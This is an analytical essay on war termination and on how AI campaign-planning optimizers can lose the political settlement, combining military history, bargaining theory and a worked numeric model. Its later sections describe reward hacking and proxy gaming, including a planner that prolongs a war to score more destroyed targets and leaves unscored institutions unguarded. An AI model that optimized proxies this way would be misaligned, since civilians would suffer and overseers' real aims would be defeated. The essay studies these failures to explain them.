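# War Termination and Post-Conflict Aims in AI Campaign Planning

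## How wars end and what a campaign plan is for

War termination is the process by which the parties to a war stop fighting and settle the terms on which they stop. The political settlement is the arrangement of power, territory and government that they live under afterwards. A campaign plan is narrower, covering a series of linked military operations meant to reach a strategic aim in one theatre, such as Western Europe in 1944 or Kuwait and southern Iraq in 1991. Staff officers write these plans, and armed forces and researchers have begun experimenting with AI systems that draft or compare them.

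An AI campaign planner needs a way to compare plans, and the most convenient measure is victory over the opposing force. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a planner told to win the campaign would also plan for what comes after it. The evidence therefore has to come from how wars have ended, what human planners did about the ending, and how optimizing software treats an aim that its instructions leave out. How wars end comes first because a plan could safely leave out the settlement if defeating the enemy's army reliably produced it.

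### From the political aim down to the task

Most Western planning doctrine still rests on the idea that war is the continuation of policy by other means, which comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. The political purpose comes first and determines the scale and direction of the fighting. *Converting a Political- to a Military-Strategic Objective* (Vego, 2024) treats translating that purpose into a military objective as the most critical step before a state uses force. Milan Vego, who teaches operational art at the US Naval War College, also concedes that there is no consensus on how to do this, that little has been published about it, and that it is largely an art. There is therefore no agreed procedure to encode in software.

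The Gulf War of 1990–91 is a fairly clear example of leaders setting political objectives before choosing military options. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for military options. Powell insisted on knowing the political objectives first (Vego, 2025, *Determining Political Objectives*). The coalition's aims were an unconditional Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, the return of the Kuwaiti government, security for Saudi Arabia and the Gulf, and the safety of American citizens. The coalition also wanted to avoid weakening Iraq so much that Iran would fill the power vacuum.

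To meet those aims, the coalition set a military objective of driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and destroying the Republican Guard, the regime's best divisions. Its forces would win control of the air, cut the supply routes into Kuwait, and then swing an armoured force through the desert to the west to hit the Guard from the flank. Each brigade in that force had its own ground to take. Each level of the plan gives the reason for the one below it. The brigade attacks so that the corps can reach the Guard, the corps destroys the Guard so that Iraq cannot retake Kuwait, and Kuwait's safety matters because the coalition wanted a stable Gulf. Feedback gets worse at higher levels, since a brigade commander knows by nightfall whether he holds his ground, but nobody can know for years whether the Gulf is stable.

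Doctrine has names for the upper links. The end state, in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), is a political statement of the conditions that would make an acceptable conclusion. The alliance's governments are to supply it well before they commit forces, and it should describe a self-sustaining situation. The military end state is narrower and consists of the conditions after which armed force is no longer the main means of reaching the political aim. *JP 5-0*, the American joint planning manual, makes attaining it one of the purposes of operational-level planning. Termination criteria are the stated conditions that must hold before commanders end military operations. In the 1991 Gulf War, they would have been brief: no Iraqi troops in Kuwait, and the Kuwaiti government back in its capital.

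Officers disagree about how useful end states are, but two features of the NATO scheme matter either way. First, ending a war usually requires the parties to accept terms, and the process can continue past the ceasefire into stabilisation and reconstruction. Second, NATO divides strategic objectives into military and non-military ones, and leaves the non-military ones to diplomacy, information and economic policy. A planning tool that handles only the military objectives can complete all its tasks while nobody has worked on the non-military ones.

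Something like that happened in 1991, when the coalition met its criteria after a hundred hours of ground fighting. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and a large part of the Republican Guard escaped north. Rebellions broke out in the south and north of Iraq within days, and the regime crushed them with the troops and helicopters it had left. Washington had hoped Iraqis would remove Saddam and did not intend to take part in rebuilding the country. Vego calls the ending confused and ambiguous and says it harmed American interests. That is a little harsh, since the coalition freed Kuwait as promised. But it ended the war with a ceasefire and a list of demands rather than a settlement with the Iraqi government.

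A campaign planner, human or artificial, can reasonably leave the postwar settlement to others, but only as long as somebody really is working on it and the two plans fit together when the armies arrive. The February 1944 order that sent General Dwight Eisenhower into France told him to strike at the heart of Germany and destroy its armed forces. Vego holds it up as a model of clarity, and the passage he quotes contains nothing about how Germans would live afterwards. A commission of British, American and Soviet representatives in London was already working on surrender terms and occupation zones. In Vego's account, ending the enemy's organised resistance achieves a major part of the political objective, and the rest depends on consolidating the success after hostilities.

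### Why beating an army does not end a war

The belief that one battle can decide a war comes largely from Waterloo, according to Strachan (2026) in *How do wars end?* Hew Strachan, a British military historian, wrote the study for IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. He argues that nineteenth-century soldiers took Waterloo as proof of this belief, but that the long peace after 1815 owed more to the memory of twenty-three years of war, and to the fear of revolution, than to the battle.

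He gives several counterexamples. Marlborough won at Blenheim in 1704, but the War of the Spanish Succession lasted another nine years. The Prussians destroyed the French emperor's army at Sedan in 1870 and he lost his throne, but the French kept fighting. The Soviet Union lost three million men between June and December 1941 and fought on. The First World War, by contrast, ended with the German army still in France, intact and claiming to be unbeaten.

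Strachan's explanation goes back to Clausewitz, who linked war with three groups inside a state: the government, the armed forces and the people. An army can collapse while the government and the people are still willing to fight, and each group may want to stop at a different time and for a different reason. After 1807 several European princes were ready to make peace with Napoleon, but their subjects, who had to live under French occupation, were unwilling to. In 1917, by contrast, hungry populations wanted a way out while their governments resolved to continue. The Americans who invaded Iraq in 2003 repeated the old mistake of misjudging the people, expecting a welcome and lacking a workable plan for occupying the country.

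Belligerents also bargain over peace while they are still fighting. Either side can escalate to improve its bargaining position, or offer one member of an enemy alliance a separate peace to beat the rest. This is one reason Strachan describes termination as protracted and liable to be reversed. He claims that all wars end with negotiation, even those fought for unconditional surrender. In 1945 the Japanese got an assurance about their emperor, and the Allies dealt with Karl Dönitz, Hitler's appointed successor, because he had at least a weak claim to speak for Germany. The claim is too strong as a universal rule, since Rome ended its quarrel with Carthage in 146 BC by destroying the city and killing or enslaving the population, as Strachan himself recounts. It is a fair generalisation about modern wars between states, so a plan to beat a modern state needs some idea of whom the victor will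 talk to afterwards.

Similar victories can lead to very different settlements, as two wars that Prussia won within five years of each other show. In 1866 Prussia beat Austria, and the king and his generals wanted to press their advantage. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, opposed them. He wanted to finish before France could interfere, he thought a triumphal entry into Vienna would wound Austrian pride for no gain, and he hoped to "reserve the possibility of becoming friends again" (quoted in Vego). Austria lost its authority in Germany but kept its territorial integrity. In 1871 the Germans took Alsace and Lorraine from France, along with an indemnity of five billion francs, and France never accepted the loss of the provinces.

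Success can also change the aim. In June 1950 the United Nations called for repelling the North Korean attack on South Korea and restoring "peace and security", a phrase it did not define. After the landing at Inchon in September, the US Joint Chiefs authorised General Douglas MacArthur to cross the old border and destroy the North Korean army. They also asked him for plans to occupy the North. By Vego's account, the Chiefs meant occupation as a contingency, but MacArthur took it as his mission. China intervened in October, and Washington did not return to its original limited aim until May 1951. Strachan regards this kind of drift as normal. He argues that war typically changes policy, and that Clausewitz's famous sentence about war as a continuation of policy describes what ought to happen far more often than what does happen.

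Two earlier books turned these observations into advice. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later served as a senior Pentagon official, published *Every War Must End* in 1971, during the Vietnam War. He complained that military staffs plan the opening campaigns in great detail but give little thought to how the last one leads to peace, although a nation's interests depend on the outcome of the war and only indirectly on the outcome of any campaign in it. One of his cases was Japan in 1941, whose leaders had a precise plan for the first strikes but only a vague hope that the Americans would then tire of the war. Powell admired the book enough to circulate passages from it to his colleagues during the Gulf War.

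Gideon Rose, then editor of *Foreign Affairs*, examined America's wars from 1917 to Iraq in *How Wars End* (2010). He argued that war has a coercive side, which is about beating the enemy, and a constructive side, which is about what replaces him, and that American leaders repeatedly neglected the second. When they did think about the ending, they mostly tried to avoid the mistakes of the previous war. Rose recommended starting with a picture of the desired peace and planning backwards from it. Both authors argue from selected cases, and Rose's are all American, so neither can show how often good planning for the end of a war produces a good ending. Strachan, writing in 2026, still finds that much less has been written about how wars end than about how they start, and suggests that the complexity of the process may be part of the reason.

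### Fighting as bargaining

Political scientists have a more abstract account that makes clear what a battle can and cannot do. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why two sides fight when war harms both and there should nearly always be some deal they would both prefer. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them. Another is that a side may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the deal. He also considered stakes that nobody can divide, but thought them less important. Dan Reiter applied the same reasoning to the endings of wars in a 2009 book, also titled *How Wars End*. On this view, fighting stops when both sides prefer a deal to more fighting.

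In a simple example, two states, A and B, quarrel over a province worth 100 points. If they fight to the finish, the winner takes the whole province and each side loses 10 points from the fighting. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 60 minus 10, or 50, for A and 40 minus 10, or 30, for B. Neither side has a reason to fight if A gets between 50 and 70 points of the province and B gets the rest. This is the bargaining range, and its width of 20 points is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

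| Situation | A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the battle | 60% | 50 | 70 |
| After A wins a big battle | 80% | 70 | 90 |
| After B has rearmed | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| With B's rearmament under control | 70% | 60 | 80 |

Suppose A wins a big battle and its chance of winning the war rises to 80 per cent. The range moves up to 70–90. A can ask for 20 points more than before, and many deals are still better for both sides than fighting on.

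Private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose B has reserves that A does not know about, and so puts A's chance of winning at only 40 per cent. B will let A have at most 50, A wants at least 70, and the war continues. B cannot solve the problem by announcing its reserves, because it would make the same announcement if it had none. Here, more fighting does help to end the war, slowly and with heavy losses, by showing whether the reserves exist.

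A lack of trust prolongs a war in a different way. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 80 per cent today, and know that it will fall to 50 in two years, once B has rebuilt its army and found an ally. B could then get 40 by fighting, so it would break any deal that left A more than 60. Suppose also that A cares about the next ten years. Fighting on now is worth 70 to A, assuming that a final victory stops B from coming back. The best deal B could offer is to hand over the whole province tomorrow, which would give A 100 for two years and at most 60 for the next eight, an average of 68. B would gladly promise not to rearm, but nothing would make the promise binding, so A fights on even though it has won its battle and a range of deals would suit both sides at today's odds.

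An arrangement that holds the odds steady would end this war. Suppose inspectors, a demilitarised strip and a foreign garrison keep A's chance of winning from falling below 70 per cent, without destroying any tanks. A split of 75 to 25 then suits both sides throughout. A gets more than the 70 it could win by fighting on, and B gets more than the 20 it could win by breaking the agreement, even after the two years are up.

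Reiter argued that states facing this problem often refuse to negotiate even when the war is going badly, or hold out for total victory so that they need not trust the enemy. The classic case is Britain in May 1940. It was losing, so by the first half of the theory it should have been lowering its demands, but Churchill did not believe that Hitler would keep to any terms he signed. A milder form of the problem arose with Iraq after 1991. The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles under inspection. The United States never trusted that it had done so, and twelve years of sanctions, inspections and air strikes followed.

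The account treats a state as one calculating person, which conflicts with Strachan's three groups. It also leaves out that leaders may keep a hopeless war going because they would lose their office or their lives if it ended. Clausewitz argued more simply that when the effort a war demands exceeds the value of its political object, the state must give up the object and peace must follow. Bargaining theory explains why that rule so often fails in practice, since both sides have to stop and each has to believe the other will not start again. The war in Ukraine fits this explanation well enough. When the United States pressed for peace in the spring of 2025, Ukraine wanted a ceasefire first and Russia wanted an immediate settlement on its own terms. Strachan's reading is that neither had given up its war aims, so the war was still useful to both.

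### What it means to optimize

An optimizing planner searches for the option with the highest score under a rule called the objective function. It generates many courses of action, or possible ways of carrying out a mission, estimates the results of each, scores them and keeps the best. A feature of a plan that isn't scored can affect the choice only through its effect on something that is. Suppose one plan for taking a city needs nine days and wrecks the police force, the power station and the land registry, while another needs twelve days and causes more casualties but leaves all three working. A battlefield objective, which counts only combat results such as time, losses, ground taken and targets destroyed, will always favor the nine-day plan because it gives no value to keeping those institutions working. Human staffs have also lost sight of larger aims in this way. In Vietnam, Strachan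 recounts, the US Army was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day by 1967, more than anyone could digest, and the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress by default. An objective can also leave out a distant aim less obviously, for instance by using a cut-off date that is too early. A human officer given a badly written order can still draw on other knowledge and may ask who will run the city, but a planner that only maximizes a score has no other knowledge to draw on. A planner built on a language model might raise the question, since its training text includes many histories of occupations, but only testing can show whether it does so without being asked.

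## Why human planners neglect the end of a war

A human officer can ask who will run a captured city, but many staffs have gone to war without an answer. American staffs are not the only ones to have done so. Tierney's *Mastering the Endgame of War* finds the same failing in the Japanese plans of 1941, as Iklé did. Scholars and officers have blamed how people think about the future, how governments divide work, and how success affects the winners. These causes predate AI planners, and some would affect software more than others. Replacing a tired or ambitious officer with a machine removes neglect caused by his fatigue or ambition, but not neglect caused by his orders, because the machine will receive the same ones.

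### Distant goals and near difficulties

The most developed psychological explanation comes from Aaron Rapport, a political scientist at Cambridge. *The Long and Short of It* (Rapport 2012) asks why George W. Bush's administration badly misjudged what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. Rapport found three ordinary explanations plausible but insufficient: planning for the aftermath may have taken too many resources away from the invasion, institutions may have favoured certain information and plans, or friction between civilians and soldiers may have got in the way. A shortage of staff time would explain a thin plan, but not why Bush and his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, were optimistic when discussing the later stages and much less so when discussing combat.

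Rapport explains this neglect with construal level theory. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) applies the theory to distance in time, arguing that people picture far-off events through a few general features and near ones through practical detail. Someone who agrees in January to give a speech in December thinks about the honour at first, and about slides and trains in the final week. In Rapport's terms, people give more weight to a goal's desirability when the action is distant and to its feasibility when it is close. Because an occupation comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, leaders at the start see how good a free Iraq would be and underestimate the costs and risks of getting there.

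*Waging War, Planning Peace* (Rapport 2015) extends the argument to four cases: the occupation of Germany, the planned American occupation of North Korea in 1950, the noncombat side of the Vietnam War in 1964 and 1965, and Iraq. The range of cases is useful because officials overlooked less in some than in others, and a theory of neglect has to explain the better assessments too.

There is reason to be cautious about Rapport's theory. His cases are all American, and what officials said in meetings is an imperfect guide to what they believed. Officials who want a war have a motive to play down its aftermath, whatever their psychology. It is also hard to say in advance which tasks count as distant. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell served both presidents Bush, and in 1991 they were wary of governing Iraq. Rapport could reply that the coalition's army was already inside Iraq in 1991, so the occupation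 was near and its difficulties were easy to see. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can class the same task as near or distant after the event. Another explanation is the difference between the presidents. The elder Bush had run the CIA and served eight years as vice-president, so he was better placed than his son to challenge confident advisers.

Recent experiments cast doubt on the psychology itself. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The experiment on distance in time repeated a study that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday act, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. The theory predicts that people will prefer the more abstract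 description, here "securing the house", when the act is far off. The gap between the near and distant groups was 0.92 standard deviations in 1998 but 0.08 in the new data. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the distant group would give more abstract answers than a random member of the near group about 74 per cent of the time with the old gap and 52 per cent with the new one, where 50 would mean no effect.

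The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference paper, also reports failures to replicate. Researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed. Defenders of the theory replied to Calderon's team in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blame inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance, and they report a new study that does find the effect of time.

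None of this tests Rapport's account directly. Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think and deliberately left out ratings of desirability and feasibility, on which his explanation depends. Their participants had a mean age under 22 and were not making decisions about war. But Rapport's account holds that abstraction causes the shift from feasibility to desirability, so a near-zero effect on abstraction weakens it. His observations about Bush and Rumsfeld rest on the documentary record and still need some explanation.

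A planner that maximizes a score would not have this habit, since its designer decides how much distant results count. A planner built on a language model might copy it. Histories and memoirs often give the invasion many chapters and the aftermath a few hopeful sentences, and a model trained on such text could write detailed opening moves followed only by "establish a stable government".

### Orders, careers and things to count

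Organizational explanations do not rely on contested psychology. In *Planning and Execution of Conflict Termination* (Allotey, Chesonis et al., 1995), fifteen officers at the US Air Command and Staff College tried to explain why their profession had neglected the subject. They thought that military scholars concentrate on fighting because defeat is so terrible. They also saw a barrier between commanders and politicians, who need to work together to end a war. US law puts the armed forces under civilian control and bars commanders from political activism, while politicians are expected to leave operations alone. They added that many in the military saw conflict resolution as a matter for peace activists. The officers had no survey to support these explanations, but they were describing their own profession.

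The barrier between military and civilian planners can become a formal division of work. James Micciche, a US Army strategist, quotes General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as telling policymakers, "You pay attention to the day after, I'll pay attention to the day of." Micciche also points to Afghanistan, where for almost two decades the State and Defense departments regularly diverged on governance and on help for the Afghan security forces.

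In *War and the Art of Governance* (2017), the American strategist Nadia Schadlow finds the same reluctance much earlier in US history. According to Pennell's review, she holds that civilian and military leaders have long resisted bringing broader political objectives into military planning. She attributes this to American unease about soldiers governing civilians, dislike of anything that looks like colonial rule, and a belief that civilians should govern instead, although American soldiers have often ended up doing it.

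This cause would also affect an AI planning tool, because if a defence ministry commissions the tool alone, its instructions will cover only that ministry's share of the war.

Training and promotion also draw officers' attention away from the end of a war. Allotey and his fellow officers observed that most professional military education still centred on the planning and conduct of war. Armies also tend to promote people who have led combat units well, and an officer who spends three years on the civil administration of a province may fall behind his contemporaries. An AI planner has no career to protect, but the officers who choose its settings and approve its plans do. The planner can also acquire something like the training bias if it learns from simulated battles that stop when one army breaks, because it gets no practice at anything later.

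Planners also neglect the end of a war because combat results come in at once, while political results take so long to judge that most of the officers who wrote the plan have moved to other posts by then. Measurement is central to Lebovic's *Planning to Fail* (2019), a study of the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Lebovic argues that because policymakers' distant goals are open to interpretation, they base their decisions on short-term objectives, visible tasks and fixed timetables. They then exaggerate the benefits of the policies they prefer and overlook the costs. He attributes these errors to the people who make decisions, but the focus on visible tasks would be stronger in software built only to maximise a score.

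A lack of theory makes the problem worse. McDonnell (2009), a US Air Force colonel, argues in the thesis *National Strategic Planning* that policymakers often fail to explain how military operations will bring about the political result, so staffs write the end state in military terms. McDonnell wanted planners to state a "theory of victory" explaining why a given action should make the enemy's political system react as desired.

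McDonnell also thought there were too many links for people to track. American planners commonly list seven instruments of national power, such as diplomacy and law, and six components of an enemy state, such as its politics and infrastructure. That makes 42 pairings before anyone has written a task. McDonnell proposed software that would record planners' reasoning and expose gaps in it, while leaving the thinking to them. A machine might do this better than a human staff because it can keep track of thousands of links. But it can only check that someone has written down a reason why bombing a ministry will lead to negotiations, not whether the reason is true. That depends on the enemy state's politics, which planners have misjudged with and without software.

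### Passion, tactics and victory

In *Concluding Conflict*, an essay written as the war in Ukraine entered its third year, Micciche names three obstacles to ending wars: decoupling the war from its political goals, an excessive focus on tactics, and "victory disease". He attributes all three to the emotions that war arouses.

Hatred grows as a war goes on, and governments start acting on it when they ought to be working towards a better peace. Micciche's example is the First World War, after which the public in the victorious countries demanded harsh reparations from Germany. He thinks this contributed to the Second World War. Historians still argue about how much the reparations mattered, so the example is weaker than he makes it, although leaders in 1919 did have voters to satisfy. Software feels no hatred, but it will still work towards a vengeful aim if given one.

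The focus on tactics is a more useful idea for judging machines, because Micciche finds it in the objectives that planners set. In Vietnam, he argues, Pentagon officials translated President Johnson's policy of attrition into essentially tactical tasks, such as killing more enemy troops or bombing certain targets. More than 500,000 American servicemembers carried out those tasks and won all the major battles. Greater skill in the field could not have fixed the problem, because the orders sent there already lacked the political aim. An AI planner given the same objectives would fight the same war of attrition more efficiently.

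Victory disease, which the Japanese call *senshoubyou*, is overconfidence that comes from winning. Micciche's oldest case is Athens, which turned down several Spartan peace offers from 425 BC although it had already achieved its political objectives, and eventually lost the war. Japan's run of victories in 1941 and 1942 had a similar effect. The American decision to advance into North Korea after Inchon in 1950 looks like another instance. Leaders in this state of mind tend not to take in bad news. According to Micciche, the White House and Congress ignored repeated warnings from the government's own inspector general in the later years of the war in Afghanistan, while American forces kept succeeding tactically.

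Micciche chose these examples to fit his categories, and he does not look at winners who stopped in time, such as Bismarck in 1866. His account of how leaders go wrong is persuasive, but it does not show how often they do.

An AI planner could make the same mistake without euphoria, by extrapolating from unrepresentative engagements. Suppose it estimates enemy resistance from the last ten engagements, all of which were easy because the enemy was falling back towards its own border. Its estimate for fighting beyond the border will be too low because none of the data came from there. The people reading the estimate may still trust it, since they have just seen the tool be right ten times.

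### Safwan and Germany

In 1991 the coalition stopped its attack on Iraq on 28 February, and General Norman Schwarzkopf had three days to prepare before he met Iraqi generals on 3 March at Safwan, an airstrip just inside Iraq. Washington had given him little guidance about what the talks should achieve, so he drafted the terms himself and sent them up for approval. They dealt with military matters such as the release of prisoners, the location of minefields and a line to keep the armies apart. He also assured the Iraqis that the coalition did not mean to keep the Iraqi territory it held, which was one of the few things he could have bargained with.

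Near the end an Iraqi general asked for permission to fly helicopters, since the bombing had wrecked roads and bridges. Schwarzkopf agreed, and confirmed that this included armed ones. The regime used them against the rebels in the following weeks. Schwarzkopf maintained in his memoirs that grounding the helicopters would have made little difference, because the regime still had the tanks and artillery of some two dozen divisions that had stayed out of the battle. He may well be right, but nobody had worked out beforehand what the coalition wanted from a beaten Iraqi government besides withdrawal from Kuwait. A Security Council resolution set the more political terms, on weapons inspections, the border and compensation, a month later, when the regime had already broken most of the revolt. Gideon Rose, quoted in a Hoover Institution review of his book, says leaders "improvise furiously" when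 political questions they have ignored come back at the end of a war.

The Allies began preparing for the occupation of Germany long before their troops got there. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, so somebody would have to govern the country afterwards. The US Army had published its first field manual on military government in June 1940 and opened a school to train soldiers as civil administrators in 1942, according to a CIA review of Schadlow's book. The War Department set up a Civil Affairs Division in March 1943, and during that year Allied staff in London drafted plans for a sudden German collapse, including a division into zones. Roosevelt had favoured civilian control of liberated areas, but in November 1943 he told the War Department that the Army would have to take initial responsibility because the civilian agencies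 were not ready. Civil affairs got its own section, G-5, on the supreme headquarters staff. When American troops crossed the German border in September 1944, trained military government detachments followed them.

Planning for postwar Germany was still muddled in places. Roosevelt wrote in October 1944, "I dislike making detailed plans for a country which we do not yet occupy." He had already objected to the Army's handbook for Germany as too lenient, and his departments argued over how harshly to treat German industry until the spring of 1945. Washington replaced the resulting directive two years later with one that favoured recovery, and Germany was eventually divided into two states, which no one had set out to do in 1943.

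Roosevelt's remark is roughly what Rapport's theory would predict from a leader looking at a distant task. The Army kept planning because hundreds of its officers had no other job, which suggests that the organization can matter more than the leader's psychology. The neglect is also not a fixed trait of American soldiers, since the same army produced both results.

The comparison cannot show that planning caused the difference in outcomes. Germany was completely defeated, and its western part had a large garrison, American money and the Soviet Union next door to fear. The coalition of 1991 never meant to govern Iraq, so it had no reason to train administrators. Arguably, it neglected only to list its demands and consider what to do if Iraqis rebelled. Both cases were also chosen for their famous endings, so they are weak evidence about the many wars in between.

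### What a machine would inherit

The causes can be sorted by the route, if any, through which they would reach an AI planner.

- Fatigue, hope of promotion, hatred of the enemy and euphoria after a victory vanish in the machine itself. They remain in the people who instruct it and approve its plans.
- Split responsibility, political aims that arrive already reduced to tactical tasks, and a reliance on results that a staff can count within days all transfer through the instructions. Overconfidence can come in with the data, if the planner's estimates rest on recent easy wins.
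- The habit of describing the aftermath as a hope, the greater space that writers give to battles, and the professional view that governing is somebody else's job might transfer through training text. This applies mainly to planners built on language models, and it is a conjecture.

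## Four ways an optimizing planner loses the political settlement

An optimizing planner turns its orders into a rule for scoring plans, so if the orders omit the political settlement, the score does too. Even when the settlement is included, the score may stop counting too early, the planner may misjudge how each plan affects the settlement, or a more convenient measure may outweigh it. An invented campaign with simple numbers illustrates all four problems.

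Suppose an army has orders to invade a neighbouring country and bring down its government. The planner's objective function subtracts one point per day of combat and 0.1 points per friendly death. Plan A sends the whole force straight to the capital and takes 20 days, with 100 friendly deaths, for a score of −30. Plan B uses part of the force to secure ministries and arms depots on the way and takes 35 days, with 150 friendly deaths, for a score of −50. Under Plan A, looters strip the ministries, armed gangs empty the depots, and the chance of a lasting settlement is 0.3. Under Plan B, it is 0.6. Nobody could know these chances so precisely, but treating them as known makes it easy to see where the planner goes wrong.

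### Leaving the settlement out of the score

With the score as it stands, Plan A wins by 20 points.

Now add W points for a lasting settlement, weighted by its chance. Plan A scores −30 + 0.3W and Plan B scores −50 + 0.6W, so B wins once 0.3W is more than 20, which means a W above about 67. In general, if S is a plan's battlefield score and p its chance of a lasting settlement, B wins when

$$W > \frac{S_A - S_B}{p_B - p_A}$$

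The numerator is what Plan B gives up on the battlefield, and the denominator is how much it raises the chance of peace. At the invented exchange rate, 67 points are worth 670 friendly deaths. A government that would not accept the deaths of 670 of its soldiers for a certain and lasting settlement should rationally choose Plan A. But leaving the term out amounts to setting W at zero, which few governments would do if asked to choose a value.

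### Counting that stops too early

Suppose the designers do include W, but the planner can credit it only once the settlement has proved durable, 60 months after the invasion. If the planning horizon is 12 months, the credit falls outside it, and no value of W is large enough to make the planner choose B. Designers have reasons to choose a short horizon, since forecasts get worse with every month and a longer simulation takes more computing time.

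A discount factor has a milder effect. With a monthly factor γ and a settlement that counts after T months, the threshold becomes

$$W > \frac{S_A - S_B}{\gamma^{T}\,(p_B - p_A)}$$

The formula leaves out discounting of the combat scores because the fighting is over within five weeks and discounting would change them little. With a monthly factor of 0.99, about 55 per cent of the settlement's value remains after 60 months, and the threshold rises from 67 to about 122. With 0.95, which halves the value of a result about every 13 or 14 months, less than 5 per cent remains and the threshold is about 1,450, or 14,500 friendly deaths.

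The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor because reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding results, applies the discount at every decision step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used factors from 0.5 to 0.99 in small artificial problems. If a campaign planner makes one decision a day with a factor of 0.99, a settlement five years away keeps about a hundred-millionth of its value, and W would have to exceed six billion. The designer may not have intended the factor as a judgment about the value of peace.

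A longer horizon can help even when the score counts only combat results. Suppose that in the first year after the capital falls, insurgents armed from the depots kill another 400 soldiers under Plan A and 100 under Plan B. A planner that counts those deaths scores A at −70 and B at −60, so it chooses B even though its score has no term for the settlement. The deaths reflect only part of the settlement's value, because they leave out effects on anyone outside the invading army and effects after the first year.

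### The same chances under both plans

The next version of the planner places a large value W on a lasting settlement, has a long horizon and doesn't discount, but its world model gives both plans the same chance q of producing one. Plan A then scores −30 + qW and Plan B scores −50 + qW. The qW terms cancel, so Plan A scores 20 higher whatever the value of W.

A planner could easily end up using the same chance of a settlement for every plan if its simulator represents armies in detail but has no police or civil servants. Somebody has to fill in that chance by hand, and a single figure is the simplest choice. The American expectation of a welcome in Iraq in 2003 had much the same effect, because people who expect a welcome however they arrive have little reason to plan for anything else.

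The error is hard to catch by reading the objective, because the objective includes the settlement and may give it a very large weight. The error can also inflate the expected result. With W at 1,000 and an assumed 0.6 chance of reaching the settlement under either plan, the planner reports a value of 570 for Plan A, but the true values are 270 for Plan A and 550 for Plan B.

The choice depends on the difference the planner estimates between the plans' chances of peace. If it estimates a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the threshold for W rises from 67 to 400. It could also get the sign wrong, estimating a chance of 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B because it assumes that a quick collapse discourages resistance. A's lead is then 20 + 0.1W, so officials who raise W to show how seriously they take the peace increase the lead of the plan that is less likely to bring it.

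### A stand-in for the aim

Staffs like to score things they can count by the end of the day, such as destroyed targets. If each destroyed target adds 0.01 points, and Plan A destroys 5,000 while Plan B destroys 2,000, A scores 20 and B scores −30. A's lead grows from 20 to 50. If the score also includes the settlement, the threshold for W rises from 67 to about 167.

Presumably somebody added the term because destroying targets weakens the enemy and so shortens the war. But the score already rewards a shorter war, so the new term also rewards the destruction itself. The planner can even raise its score by prolonging the war. A version of Plan A that continues bombing until day 40, with 120 deaths and 8,000 targets destroyed, scores 28, more than the original.

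*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) isolates this error in a problem with three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing and usually has to stay for a long time. In the means state, it loses one point per step. The end state gives a large reward and sends the agent back to wait. The best policy is to pass through the means as quickly as possible. Suppose the end is worth 20 points, the wait lasts 100 steps on average, and a designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of one point per step. A full round then earns 21 points in about 102 steps, or about a fifth of a point per step. Staying in the means earns a whole point per step, so the optimizer stays there and never reaches the end. By the true reward, it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

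The theorem in that paper covers only this small problem, in which the agent goes on forever, whereas a campaign has to stop. But war has both of the features that Marklund et al. think make an environment prone to the failure. The end brings a large reward but comes rarely, and the means is available again every day.

### When the errors combine

One condition covers all four cases. Let c be the points per target, n the number of targets, and put a hat on p to show that it is the planner's estimate. Plan B wins when

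$$\gamma^{T}\,(\hat p_B - \hat p_A)\,W \;>\; (S_A - S_B) + c\,(n_A - n_B)$$

and the left side is zero if T lies beyond the horizon. Leaving the settlement out, discounting it and underestimating the gap between the plans all shrink the left side. The target bonus adds to the right.

| How the planner is set up | W above which Plan B wins |
|---|---|
| Settlement scored, everything else correct | 67 |
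| Monthly discount factor of 0.99 | 122 |
| Target bonus | 167 |
| Monthly discount factor of 0.95 | 1,450 |
| Horizon shorter than 60 months | none |
| Same chance of settlement assumed for both plans | none |
| Factor of 0.99, target bonus, and a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 914 |

None of the errors in the last row looks outrageous, and an official reviewing each setting separately might approve it. But the errors multiply, so the threshold ends up almost fourteen times too high.

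### What the theorem says

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about objectives with missing terms. In its model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The machine moves through possible states until its objective is as high as it can go.

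The first result is that if the machine settles at a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum there. The proof carries over well to a campaign. Suppose the best-scoring plan still has a battalion guarding the central bank. Moving that battalion to the attack would end the war an hour sooner and raise the score, so the plan was not the best. The same argument applies to every other guard battalion, so the best-scoring plan leaves nothing guarded.

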